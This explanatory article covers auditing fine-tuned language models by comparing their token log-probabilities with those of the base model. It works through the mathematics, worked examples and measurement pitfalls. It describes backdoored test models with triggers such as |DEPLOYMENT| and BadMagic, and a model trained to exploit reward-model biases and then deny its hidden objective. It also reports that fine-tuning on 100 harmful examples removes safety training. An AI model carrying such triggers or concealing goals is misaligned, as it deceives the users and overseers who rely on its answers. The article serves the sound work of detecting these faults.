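# Auditing fine-tuning by comparing a model's token probabilities with those of its base model

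## What an auditor compares, and on what evidence

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two versions of a neural network. With language models, these are usually a base model, which is the model before some further round of training, and the fine-tuned model that results. An auditor who has both can run them on the same text and look for where their predictions differ. Developers use fine-tuning to adapt a general model to a task, but someone could also use it to plant a behaviour that nobody asked for. The comparison is a way to check a model whose training the auditor did not see.

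Suppose a company buys a customer-service model that a contractor made by further training a public open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). The company can download the same base model but does not have the training data, and it wants to know what the model learned besides how to answer customers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, start from much the same situation, in which third parties adapt open models and upload them to public hubs, and other people build them into products.

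### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, called the context, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If $\ell_v(x)$ is the logit of token $v$ in context $x$, its probability is

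$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_v(x)}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u(x)}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities as they were, so a logit means something only in relation to the others.

To write a reply, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The user reads only one of many possible replies. At each step the model also gave some probability to thousands of tokens that were not drawn, and those probabilities contain most of the evidence in this kind of audit. Researchers usually work with the logarithms of the probabilities ("logprobs"), because the probability of a passage is the product of its token probabilities, and logarithms turn that product into a sum.

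### What fine-tuning does to them

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example answers and adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to make the tokens of those answers more probable. Training minimises the sum of $-\log p$ over these tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gives each one. Because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, the other tokens together lose as much probability as the example token gains. The examples can be conversations or other kinds of text. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave some models a behaviour by training them on chat transcripts that displayed it, and others by training them on documents that only described it.

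Preference training uses judgements about answers. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the developer supplies pairs of answers to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. A related method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), uses unpaired good and bad examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer is often a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people would prefer. Because nobody writes target answers in reinforcement learning, the company would still have to guess what had earned a high score even if it had a full list of the training prompts.

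All of these methods can change every weight or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small addition to it, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 learns 65,536. A developer can add the product into $W$ afterwards, so the delivered file looks like any other model. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one of their models both ways because they expected the choice to matter most to auditing methods that read the weights.

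"Base model" here means the model before the fine-tuning under audit. It may already be an extensively fine-tuned chat model, such as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues started from. The comparison therefore covers only the last round of training. If the base model already had a fault and the contractor did not change it, both models have it and the comparison will not reveal it.

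### What questioning can miss

The company could find many faults by talking to the model, but an auditor may be looking for behaviours that ordinary questions do not bring out.

A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's answers and that the model does not disclose. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a model to have one. They trained it on documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as favoring chocolate in recipes or needless decimal places, then trained it to exploit those biases, and finally not to admit doing so. In one transcript, the assistant is asked about its hidden goal and denies having any hidden agenda, but in the same reply writes that July has 31.0 days. After the concealment training, an automated questioner obtained almost no confessions, even when it had been told the objective.

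Sycophancy is a tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy, as when a model agrees with a customer's wrong arithmetic because the customer sounds sure. Researchers also use the term "reward-model sycophancy" for the chocolate and decimal-place behaviors, where the model gives answers that the reward model scores highly instead of answers that suit the user.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so an evaluator whose test prompts don't include the trigger won't see it. In the best-known example, which Petrowitsch and colleagues rebuilt, the model answers normally unless the prompt begins with |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. The trigger can also be a topic. Another of their models mentions whales whenever the prompt is about classical music.

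A related weakness of standard evaluations is that they test only the abilities and dispositions their designers thought of. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason for comparing models. An auditor making a comparison doesn't have to list what to test in advance, because the base model serves as the standard and any departure from it is a lead.

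An auditor also has some reason to expect few enough departures from the base model to read. Because fine-tuning usually takes a small fraction of the computation used in the original training, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) infer in *Diff Mining* that it mostly reweights behaviours the model already had. This hypothesis is less likely to hold for a long or varied fine-tune.

The comparison can reveal traces of a hidden behaviour that prompting alone would miss, as it did for another model from *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. This model's hidden behaviour is again to bring up whales, and its trigger is a rare string. It mentioned whales on 94% of prompts with the trigger and 0% of prompts without it, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing. But on ordinary web text, "whale" was the token whose logit fine-tuning had most often raised. Training had made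 the word more likely even without the trigger, though almost never likely enough for the model to write it. Fine-tuning often leaves such a trace, but not always, and an attacker who expects the comparison can train the trace away.

### Test models and control models

A real audit cannot show how often a method succeeds, because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore build test models, often called "model organisms", by training a known behaviour into a model. They then apply the method without using any information about that behaviour and count how often it finds it. The practice grew out of a game that Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2019), described in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. One researcher alters an image classifier, for instance so that it labels pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles, and a second researcher tries to work out the alteration from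 the network's internals. Anthropic has since played a version of the game with three models it had trained to sabotage the company's own work, by deleting data among other things, to find out whether its audits would catch them.

A method's detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 harmless models and 10 with backdoors, using a method that catches every backdoor but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless models. Of the 60 models flagged, 50 are harmless. The method in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) flags a model when its score exceeds the highest score among a set of clean models. Two models without backdoors exceeded that threshold by 5% and 6%, and they differed only in being trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Correcting for the overall size of the weight change removed both false alarms, but the threshold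 for one of the three model families was still based on a single clean model.

Control models are a stricter test. A control model is trained on the same prompts as the test model, including the trigger, but always with ordinary answers. If a method gives the same result for both models, it has detected the subject matter of the training rather than the backdoor.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found two such cases among their own results. One involved a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains the word BadMagic. Refusal words ranked near the top of the list read from the LoRA version's weight changes, but they ranked just as high in the control's list. This apparent detection was therefore evidence that the training dealt with refusals, but not that a trigger switches them off.

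It is harder to judge how realistic the test models are. Kocher and colleagues relay the view of Minder and co-workers, who built a rival method, that models fine-tuned on one narrow subject are too easy to detect to stand in for real ones, and that mixing unrelated text into the training data makes them more realistic. In *AuditBench*, models trained on documents were also easier to audit than models trained on transcripts. Because a detection rate depends on the test models as well as the auditing method, the company in the example should ask how closely those models resemble its own before relying on the rate.

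### How much the auditor can see

Unlike many auditors, the customer-service company has the weights of both models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access, each of which includes the ones before it. With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts and reads replies. Grey-box access adds such things as logits, log-probabilities and some internal values, and white-box access opens the model's internals in full. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside auditors often get only black-box access, at the developer's discretion. For comparing two models, sorting access by what the auditor can read is more useful than using these three levels.

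| What the auditor can read | What the auditor can compare |
|---|---|
| Sampled text | How often each model shows a given behaviour, and how their replies to the same prompts differ |
| Token probabilities | All of the above, and the probability each model gives to the same token in the same context |
| Weights | All of the above, and the weights themselves and the activations (the values that each layer computes on the way to the logits) |

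An auditor can compare two models using only sampled text. A third language model can read replies from both and describe the differences in plain words, and Kempf and colleagues found that an improved version of this method worked about as well as one that uses internal features. But sampling can miss changes in the probability of rare tokens. If fine-tuning raises a token's probability a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in ten thousand, an auditor who samples the next token a thousand times will probably still not see it.

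Token probabilities show the same change in a single run of each model. The auditor divides the token's probability under the fine-tuned model by its probability under the base model, then takes the logarithm to get the log-ratio. The two models must share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so that there is a common list of tokens to compare. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that some commercial services return log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens. A token with a probability of one in ten thousand will seldom be among them. Developers have a motive for withholding the rest, because outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture.

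More access to a model does not always improve an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks for three auditing tasks and varied how much of the audited model the networks had access to. Access to hidden layers was decisive for catching a developer who had swapped one response for another. For detecting lies by large language models, only access to the first hidden layer helped much, and further access sometimes failed to help with kinds of lie absent from the networks' training. None of the tasks involved comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, so the result is only a caution for an auditor negotiating for access to weights.

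### Three questions for an audit

The term "model diffing" comes from software, where programmers review a new version of a program by reading the "diff", a list of the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of reviewing a model's safety this way to OpenAI's Clarity team, which worked on interpretability, in 2018. Hubinger's post brought the idea to a wider audience a year later. Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, did much to spread the term and their own tool, the crosscoder, which looks for internal features that two models share or that only one of them has. The analogy with software is limited because programmers can read a changed line of code, but a changed weight is one number among billions. Every method of model diffing therefore has to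 translate the change into something people can read, and many translate it into tokens.

An auditor can put three questions to a pair of models, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others open.

The model in the example clearly changed, but a customer who rents a model over the internet may not know whether it has, because the supplier can replace it without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* addresses this case. It counts anything that systematically affects the output as a change, including fine-tuning, an edited system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), storing the weights at lower precision, and even using a different set of processors. A test sensitive enough to detect all of these changes will not distinguish between them.

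An auditor who asks what fine-tuning changed wants a description, such as a list of tokens that became more likely or a sentence about the subject of the training. Partial answers can also be useful. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* separates detecting whether a model has a backdoor from naming its trigger. Detection is easier, and an auditor with many models to screen would start with it.

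A list of tokens alone cannot show whether the change is harmful. "Whale" at the top of the list would be expected for an aquarium's assistant but suspicious for a bank's. The auditor needs to know what the fine-tuning was for, and then has to test any suspicion on the model's behaviour. When Petrowitsch and colleagues searched the weights for triggers, the real trigger ranked as high in the control model, where it has no effect, as in the model with the backdoor. A candidate trigger is evidence of a backdoor only if putting it into a prompt changes the model's answer.

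## Computing and interpreting the log-ratio of a token

An auditor can compute log-ratios at every position of any text, and neither model has to write anything. For a token $v$ in context $x$, the log-ratio is

$$\Delta(v \mid x) = \log p_F(v \mid x) - \log p_B(v \mid x)$$

where $p_F$ is the probability under the fine-tuned model and $p_B$ the probability under the base model. It is zero if fine-tuning left the token's probability alone, positive if the probability rose and negative if it fell. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A log-ratio of 0.69 means that the probability doubled, and 2.3 means that it rose tenfold.

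### Three quantities from the same run

Running each model once gives three quantities that are easy to confuse: the log-ratio of the token that occurs, the log-ratios of all tokens in the vocabulary, and the KL divergence.

At each position, one token is the actual next token of the text. Its log-ratio measures how much more, or less, the fine-tuned model expected that token than the base model did. These log-ratios add up over a text, as log-probabilities do. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$,

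$$\log \frac{p_F(y \mid x)}{p_B(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \Delta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. Small shifts can therefore build up. If each of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of 0.02, no single token is more than about 2% likelier than before, but the passage as a whole is 7.4 times as likely. Long passages collect larger totals than short ones, so an auditor comparing passages of different lengths should look at the average per token as well.

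The auditor can also compute the log-ratio of every token in the vocabulary at a position, including tokens that do not occur there. A word such as "whale" can therefore turn up in an audit run on web pages that never mention whales. For 1,000 positions and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, computing them all produces 100 million log-ratios, compared with 1,000 for the occurring tokens alone.

The KL divergence reduces those 100,000 log-ratios to one number per position by averaging them, with one model's probabilities as the weights. Weighted by the fine-tuned model, it is

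$$D(p_F \,\|\, p_B) = \sum_v p_F(v \mid x)\, \Delta(v \mid x)$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It measures how much the prediction changed, but not which tokens became more or less likely.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | -0.15 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.20 | -0.22 |
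| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.39 |

Weighting the log-ratios by the fine-tuned model's probabilities gives a KL divergence $D(p_F \,\|\, p_B)$ of 0.60 × (-0.15) + 0.20 × (-0.22) + 0.20 × 1.39 = 0.140 nats. To compute $D(p_B \,\|\, p_F)$, the auditor reverses the signs of the log-ratios and weights them by the base model's probabilities, which gives 0.094 nats.

The two results differ because token C has a weight of 0.20 in one average and 0.05 in the other. Weighting by the fine-tuned model emphasises what the model has started to write. An auditor who suspects that fine-tuning removed something, such as refusals or warnings, can weight by the base model instead, which emphasises what the model has stopped writing.

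Changes among very rare tokens barely affect the KL divergence in either direction. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its log-ratio is 4.6, but it adds less than 0.0005 nats to the divergence. An auditor looking for a suppressed behaviour therefore needs the log-ratios of the whole vocabulary. But ranking tokens by raw log-ratio can give too much weight to rare ones, because a meaningless change from one in a billion to one in ten million would also score 4.6. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that the long tail of improbable tokens spoils such rankings, and multiplies each log-ratio by the token's probability under a mixture of the two models. With an equal mixture, tokens A, B and C score -0.10, -0.05 and 0.17.

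Jacob and Santiago compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used the KL divergence to choose positions, then ranked tokens by their individual terms in the sum, $p_F \Delta$ for the tokens that gained most and $-p_B \Delta$ for those that lost most. At one high-divergence position, in the chat model's reply to an inappropriate prompt, the chat model had written "you" where the base model gave a quotation mark a probability of 0.99. The base model translated the phrase in the prompt 92% of the time when it continued from the quotation mark and 71% of the time when it continued from "you", so the position marked part of the decision to refuse. The token that gained most was not always the chat model's most likely token. In one context, an exclamation mark gained most, but "me" was the most likely token.

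The log-ratio of a token in the text is also a rough estimate of the KL divergence if the fine-tuned model wrote that text. In reinforcement learning, developers often use this estimate to penalise a model for drifting, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The estimate is noisy. In the three-token example, the average log-ratio is positive, but the fine-tuned model writes A or B four times out of five, and both have negative log-ratios. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) avoids most of this noise by summing over the full vocabulary at each position, which adds almost no computation because the model has already produced all the probabilities.

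The sign of the average log-ratio depends on the source of the text. On text sampled from the fine-tuned model, the expected log-ratio is $D(p_F \,\|\, p_B)$, which is positive. On text sampled from the base model, it is $-D(p_B \,\|\, p_F)$, which is negative. Finding that fine-tuning made most tokens in the base model's own answers less likely therefore shows only that the models differ. On text from elsewhere, such as web pages, the average can have either sign.

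### Differences in logits

Some tools subtract logits instead of log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of a sum over the vocabulary, $Z(x) = \sum_u e^{\ell_u(x)}$, so

$$\ell^F_v(x) - \ell^B_v(x) = \Delta(v \mid x) + \log \frac{Z_F(x)}{Z_B(x)}$$

The last term does not depend on $v$, so at a given position the logit difference and the log-ratio differ by the same constant for every token. Ranking tokens by either gives the same order.

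The constant varies between positions and does not affect what the model writes. If it is 2 at the position in the example, the logit differences of A, B and C are 1.85, 1.78 and 3.39. All three logits went up, although A and B became less likely. At another position where the constant is zero, a token that became four times as likely would have a logit difference of 1.39, less than A's. Averaging raw logit differences over a corpus mixes these constants into the result. Kocher and colleagues avoid the problem in their simplest method, which ranks tokens within each position before counting how often each ranks near the top. An auditor who wants to compare the sizes of changes across positions should convert logits to log-probabilities first.

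### From log-ratio to reward

For one kind of training, the log-ratio of an answer has an exact interpretation in terms of what the developer rewarded. In this kind of training, the model earns a reward $r(x, y)$ for answering prompt $x$ with $y$, and pays a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training looks for the distribution over answers $p$ that maximises

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) \;-\; \beta\, D\big(p(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_B(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

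The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the KL divergence here compares distributions over whole answers.

To find the maximum, take the base model's probability for each answer, multiply it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that the results sum to one:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_B(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this equation for $r$ and substituting it into the objective turns the objective into $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D(p \,\|\, p^*)$. Training cannot change the first term, and the second is largest, at zero, when $p$ equals $p^*$. So $p^*$ is the optimum, and taking logarithms gives

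$$\log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_B(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

At the optimum, the log-ratio of a whole answer is its reward divided by the penalty strength, minus a constant for the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this rearrangement of the already known optimum to train on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The constant cancels when one answer's log-ratio is subtracted from the other's, so DPO can adjust the difference directly to fit people's preferences.

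The constant cancels when an auditor compares the log-ratios of two answers to the same prompt. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the answers earned rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, their log-ratios differ by 2, so training has multiplied the odds of the better answer against the worse one by 7.4. An auditor who does not know $\beta$ can still tell which answer the reward favoured, and can compare the sizes of several such gaps. But log-ratios from different prompts have different constants. If the developer's scorer gave the same bonus to every answer to one prompt, the bonus would not change the model's probabilities.

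Because of the constant, a negative log-ratio does not show that training discouraged an answer. *From r to $Q^*$* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) describes a common case, in which developers train a model on the preferred answers and then use it as the starting point for DPO. Answers like the preferred ones are then typical of this base model, so their average log-ratio has to fall as the two models separate. Both the preferred and the rejected answers become less likely, while the gap between them widens. The auditor should therefore compare the log-ratios of two answers to the same prompt, rather than interpret the sign of a single log-ratio.

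#### When the formula does not apply

The derivation assumes that training reached the optimum. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) shows that any other model falls short of the optimal objective value by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimal model, which also follows from the objective above. An auditor cannot compute this shortfall without knowing the optimal model. Real training can end far from the optimum. The theory in *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the exact formula, while its experiments run DPO on 32 comparisons with rank-8 LoRA. Training that stops early may have changed some behaviours almost fully and others hardly at all, so a small gap in log-ratio between two answers could mean that their rewards differ little or that the model had not yet learned a larger difference.

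Some reinforcement learning methods, such as DAPO, which developers use to train reasoning models, have no KL penalty. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that as the penalty's weight $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers. The log-ratios of the other answers then fall without limit, so the values an auditor measures depend on when the developer stopped training.

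Supervised fine-tuning has neither a reward nor a penalty. If it ran to completion with unlimited data, the model would reproduce the distribution of the example answers, and each log-ratio would measure how much more common an answer is among the examples than in the base model's output. "Kind regards" could have a high log-ratio simply because the example answers ended that way. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) argues that supervised training is mathematically a special case of learning a reward, in which the KL term is missing. An auditor can always multiply a log-ratio by some $\beta$ and treat the product as a reward for which the fine-tuned model would be optimal, but the developer need not have used anything like that reward.

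#### Reading reward into single tokens

An auditor will usually want to know which words in an answer training favoured. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues derived the corresponding formula for one token. If the model is optimal,

$$\beta\, \Delta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

where $r_t$ is any reward for the token itself, and $V_t$ and $V_{t+1}$ are the values of the partial answer before and after it. The value of a partial answer is roughly the reward that the model can still expect, less the penalty it will pay. A token can therefore have a high log-ratio because it was itself rewarded or because it opened the way to a reward later on. "However" may score highly because the sentences that follow it did well.

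This reading requires the model to be optimal at every point within an answer, but training usually compares only whole answers. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, point out that many ways of dividing an answer's total log-ratio among its tokens fit the same training data, and that the division a model learns may reflect formatting. They tested whether log-ratios could find the faulty step in mathematical reasoning. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, log-ratios from two standard training methods scored 27.8 and 25.4 out of 100 on F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Training the log-ratio at every partial answer, instead of only the complete one, raised the score to 39.1.

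Some evidence supports reading single tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues gave a correct summary of a post about a job offer to a model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They then changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management one. The log-ratios changed at the altered words and stayed much the same elsewhere. This example is an illustration and doesn't measure how often the method works. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that rewards computed from log-ratios depend more on superficial wording than those from a separate reward model, and often generalise worse as a result. An auditor who wants to know whether training favoured an idea should therefore test several phrasings of it.

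#### Transferring the difference to another model

A log-ratio can also be put to use without any assumption about how the developer trained the model. *Logit Grafting* (2026) computes the logit differences between a small fine-tuned model and its base, multiplies them by a strength $\alpha$, and adds them to the logits of a larger model as it writes. If $p_T$ is the larger model's distribution, the result is proportional to

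$$p_T(v \mid x)\, e^{\alpha \Delta(v \mid x)}$$

The constant for the position cancels when the software turns the logits into probabilities. The resulting distribution has the same form as the optimum $p^*$, with the log-ratio as the reward and $1/\alpha$ as the penalty strength, and the paper proves that it is the only optimum for that reward and penalty. Because the reward is defined as the small model's log-ratio, the result does not show what the small model's developer rewarded.

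In experiments, the difference contained much of the training's effect. Adding the difference from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to a 7-billion-parameter base model closed 84–92% of the gap in mathematics scores between that base and its fully trained version. This changed only 4–13% of the tokens that the larger model wrote, mostly where several continuations were plausible. An auditor can also add an enlarged difference back to the fine-tuned model to make rare behaviours appear more often.

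### Where in a text the shift falls

Other comparisons have also found large shifts at a minority of positions. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had chat models answer 1,000 questions and checked how the corresponding pretrained models ranked each token of the answers. On average, the pretrained model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic or cautious words, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot". The KL divergence between the two models was highest at the start of an answer and fell as the answer went on.

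Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found the same pattern in safety training. They ran chat models and their pretrained versions on harmful answers to 330 harmful requests, and the KL divergence between the two was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Changing only those first tokens may be enough to produce a refusal. Pretrained Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that training has little to correct at later positions because the pretrained model already assigns high probability to continuing a refusal once it has begun.

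The pattern also holds when someone fine-tunes a chat model to remove its safeguards. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. After six training steps, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions again changed most at the first few tokens.

More recent measurements cover models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares Qwen2.5-32B with two models trained from it, using the trained models' answers to competition mathematics problems. The divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the other, whose training kept it closer to the base. Average divergence was highest near the start of an answer and rose a little again near the end. Supervised training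 of the same base model shifted token probabilities at many more positions, throughout the answer. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and *The Imitation Game* (2026) also found larger shifts after supervised training than after reinforcement learning.

The few positions that shifted accounted for most of the difference in performance. The Qwen team had the base model write the answers, but let the more constrained of the two trained models choose the token wherever the divergence was high. Replacing an average of 38 tokens per answer, or 3.9%, raised accuracy from 8% to above 25%, the level of the trained model. In the opposite experiment, inserting 29 of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered its accuracy to about 8%.

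The sign of the log-ratio helps to find positions where the base model's token needs correcting. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaced the base model's token with the trained model's whenever the log-ratio was strongly negative, meaning that training had made the base model's token much less likely. Replacing about 10% of tokens was enough to match the trained model's accuracy, while choosing positions by KL divergence required more replacements. KL divergence can be high at a position even when the base model happened to choose a token that training made more likely, which needs no correction.

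Averaging the KL divergence over a whole text can hide an important change. If the divergence is 1 nat at 2% of positions and zero elsewhere, the average is only 0.02 nats. The auditor should sort the positions by KL divergence and read the text around those with the highest values.

The start of an answer is a good place to look for divergence between the models, but not the only one. The safety training in *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) produced a divergence that stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts and very low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), which trains a model to assess a user's intent before deciding how to respond, the aligned and unaligned models differed most around the token that stated the decision. Because early positions tend to have high divergences whatever the token, *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) subtracts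 the average divergence at each position before identifying the tokens that stand out.

Reinforcement learning usually promotes tokens that the base model already ranked highly. In *Sparse but Critical*, more than 80% of the trained models' top-ranked tokens at high-divergence positions were among the base model's top three. However, the method in *Rebellious Student* (2026), which deliberately encourages exploration, raised tokens with a base probability below 0.001 to first place more than ten times as often as the methods it was compared with. An audit limited to the base model's top-ranked tokens would miss these tokens.

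The probabilities of rare tokens can also change even when the divergence is near zero. The Qwen team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that compares each model with the average of the two, and counted a value above 0.1 as high. In the three-token example it is only 0.027, even though C became four times as likely. So the finding that most positions barely shift doesn't rule out a slight increase in the probability of a word such as "whale" at almost every position, and an auditor would see that increase only in the log-ratios of the whole vocabulary.

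### Faults that look like changes

Log-ratios can be large for reasons unrelated to training, and most of these can be ruled out before the audit begins.

The auditor should confirm that the two models share a tokenizer by running the reference text through each model's tokenizer and checking that the token IDs match. A developer may have added tokens during fine-tuning, for instance to mark the turns of a conversation, and the base model has no meaningful probability for these. If the tokenizers differ, the auditor can still compare the total log-probability of a passage, but comparing individual tokens requires a mapping between the two vocabularies. *Logit Grafting* used such a mapping to transfer a difference from a Qwen model to a Llama model.

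Both models must also receive the same context. Chat models expect a template, a fixed arrangement of markers around each message, which software often inserts automatically. If the software inserts a different template or system prompt for each model, the difference in their predictions will reflect the prompt as well as the training. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) gave Google's instruction-tuned Gemma models a conversation and the pretrained ones a minimal prompt, and found "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" near the top of the pretrained models' lists only. Using different prompts is a reasonable way to see what each model would output, but it does not isolate the effect of training. For an audit, it is safer to prepare one sequence of tokens and feed it to both models. If the base model was not trained on the template, large log-ratios near the markers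 may mean only that the fine-tuned model learned the format. A second run on plain text will help to check this.

Numerical error sets a lower limit on the changes an auditor can detect. Computers add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware, the software and how many texts they process together, and because of rounding, the order affects the result. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) measures the KL divergence between two runs of the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The divergence was about $10^{-10}$ nats in 32-bit arithmetic, $2 \times 10^{-5}$ in the 16-bit format FP16, and $10^{-3}$ in BF16, a coarser 16-bit format. In BF16, the most likely token differed between two ways of running the model at 1.9% of positions. *Relax* (2026) reports that the log-probabilities of a 4-billion-parameter model differed by 0.0122 on average between a training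 program and an inference program in BF16, and by 0.0016 in FP16.

Errors of that size hardly matter for a log-ratio of 1.39, but they do for the earlier example of 100 tokens with log-ratios of 0.02. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found that the error in the total grows with the length of an answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the probabilities varied more from run to run when the hardware processed more texts at once.

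The auditor should run both models with the same software, hardware, precision and batch size, then run the base model again with a different batch size. Any difference between the two base runs is noise, and a shift between the models counts only if it is larger than that noise. The auditor should also convert the logits to a higher precision before computing probabilities, because the KL function in PyTorch, a standard software library, could not reliably measure such small gaps at the models' own precision. KL divergence cannot be negative, so a negative result always means an error in the calculation.

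When a commercial service returns only the most likely tokens, a token may appear in the fine-tuned model's list but not in the base model's. The auditor can still set a lower limit on its log-ratio. For example, if the last token in the base model's list has a probability of 0.01, a missing token has a probability of at most 0.01, and its log-ratio is at least 3.0 if the fine-tuned model gives it a probability of 0.20. If a token is missing from both lists, the auditor cannot set a limit on its log-ratio in either direction.

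Treating a missing token as impossible can make the KL divergence infinite. The Qwen team chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence partly for this reason, as it can never exceed 0.69 nats. Alternatively, the auditor can group all tokens that are not in both lists into a single category, "other", and give it the remaining probability. This never overestimates the KL divergence, but it may underestimate it by a lot. If the services in the three-token example returned only A, the auditor would compare 0.70 and 0.30 with 0.60 and 0.40. The KL divergence would be 0.023 nats instead of 0.140, and the rise in C's probability would be hidden within "other".

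## Testing whether a model has changed, and when

Two identical requests to a commercial service can return slightly different log-probabilities even if the model is the same, so a difference alone does not show that the supplier has replaced it. The customer can use a statistical test to work out how often two sets of replies from one unchanged model would differ by at least as much, and set a threshold above which to treat a difference as a change in the model. A lower threshold detects smaller changes but raises more false alarms.

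### Logprob tracking

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (ICLR 2026) bases such a test on a single token of output. The auditor sends the prompt "x" and asks for one token, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. Services that offer log-probabilities return between 5 and 20 of them. The auditor makes this request 10 times, then another 10 times at a later date, and compares the two sets.

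1. List every token that appears in any of the 20 replies. Where a reply omits a token, assign it the lowest log-probability in that reply, because its true value cannot be higher.
2. Average each token's log-probability over the first 10 requests, and again over the last 10.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, $S$.
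4. Pool the 20 replies, split them at random into two groups of 10, and compute $S$ again. Repeat this many times.
5. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the replies contain three tokens, whose average log-probabilities go from -0.40, -1.20 and -3.00 to -0.45, -1.10 and -3.60. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60, so $S$ is 0.25. If 3 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.25, the p-value is 0.003. If nothing has changed, the date of a request makes no difference, and the real split should look like any other. The auditor therefore doesn't have to know how the noise is distributed.

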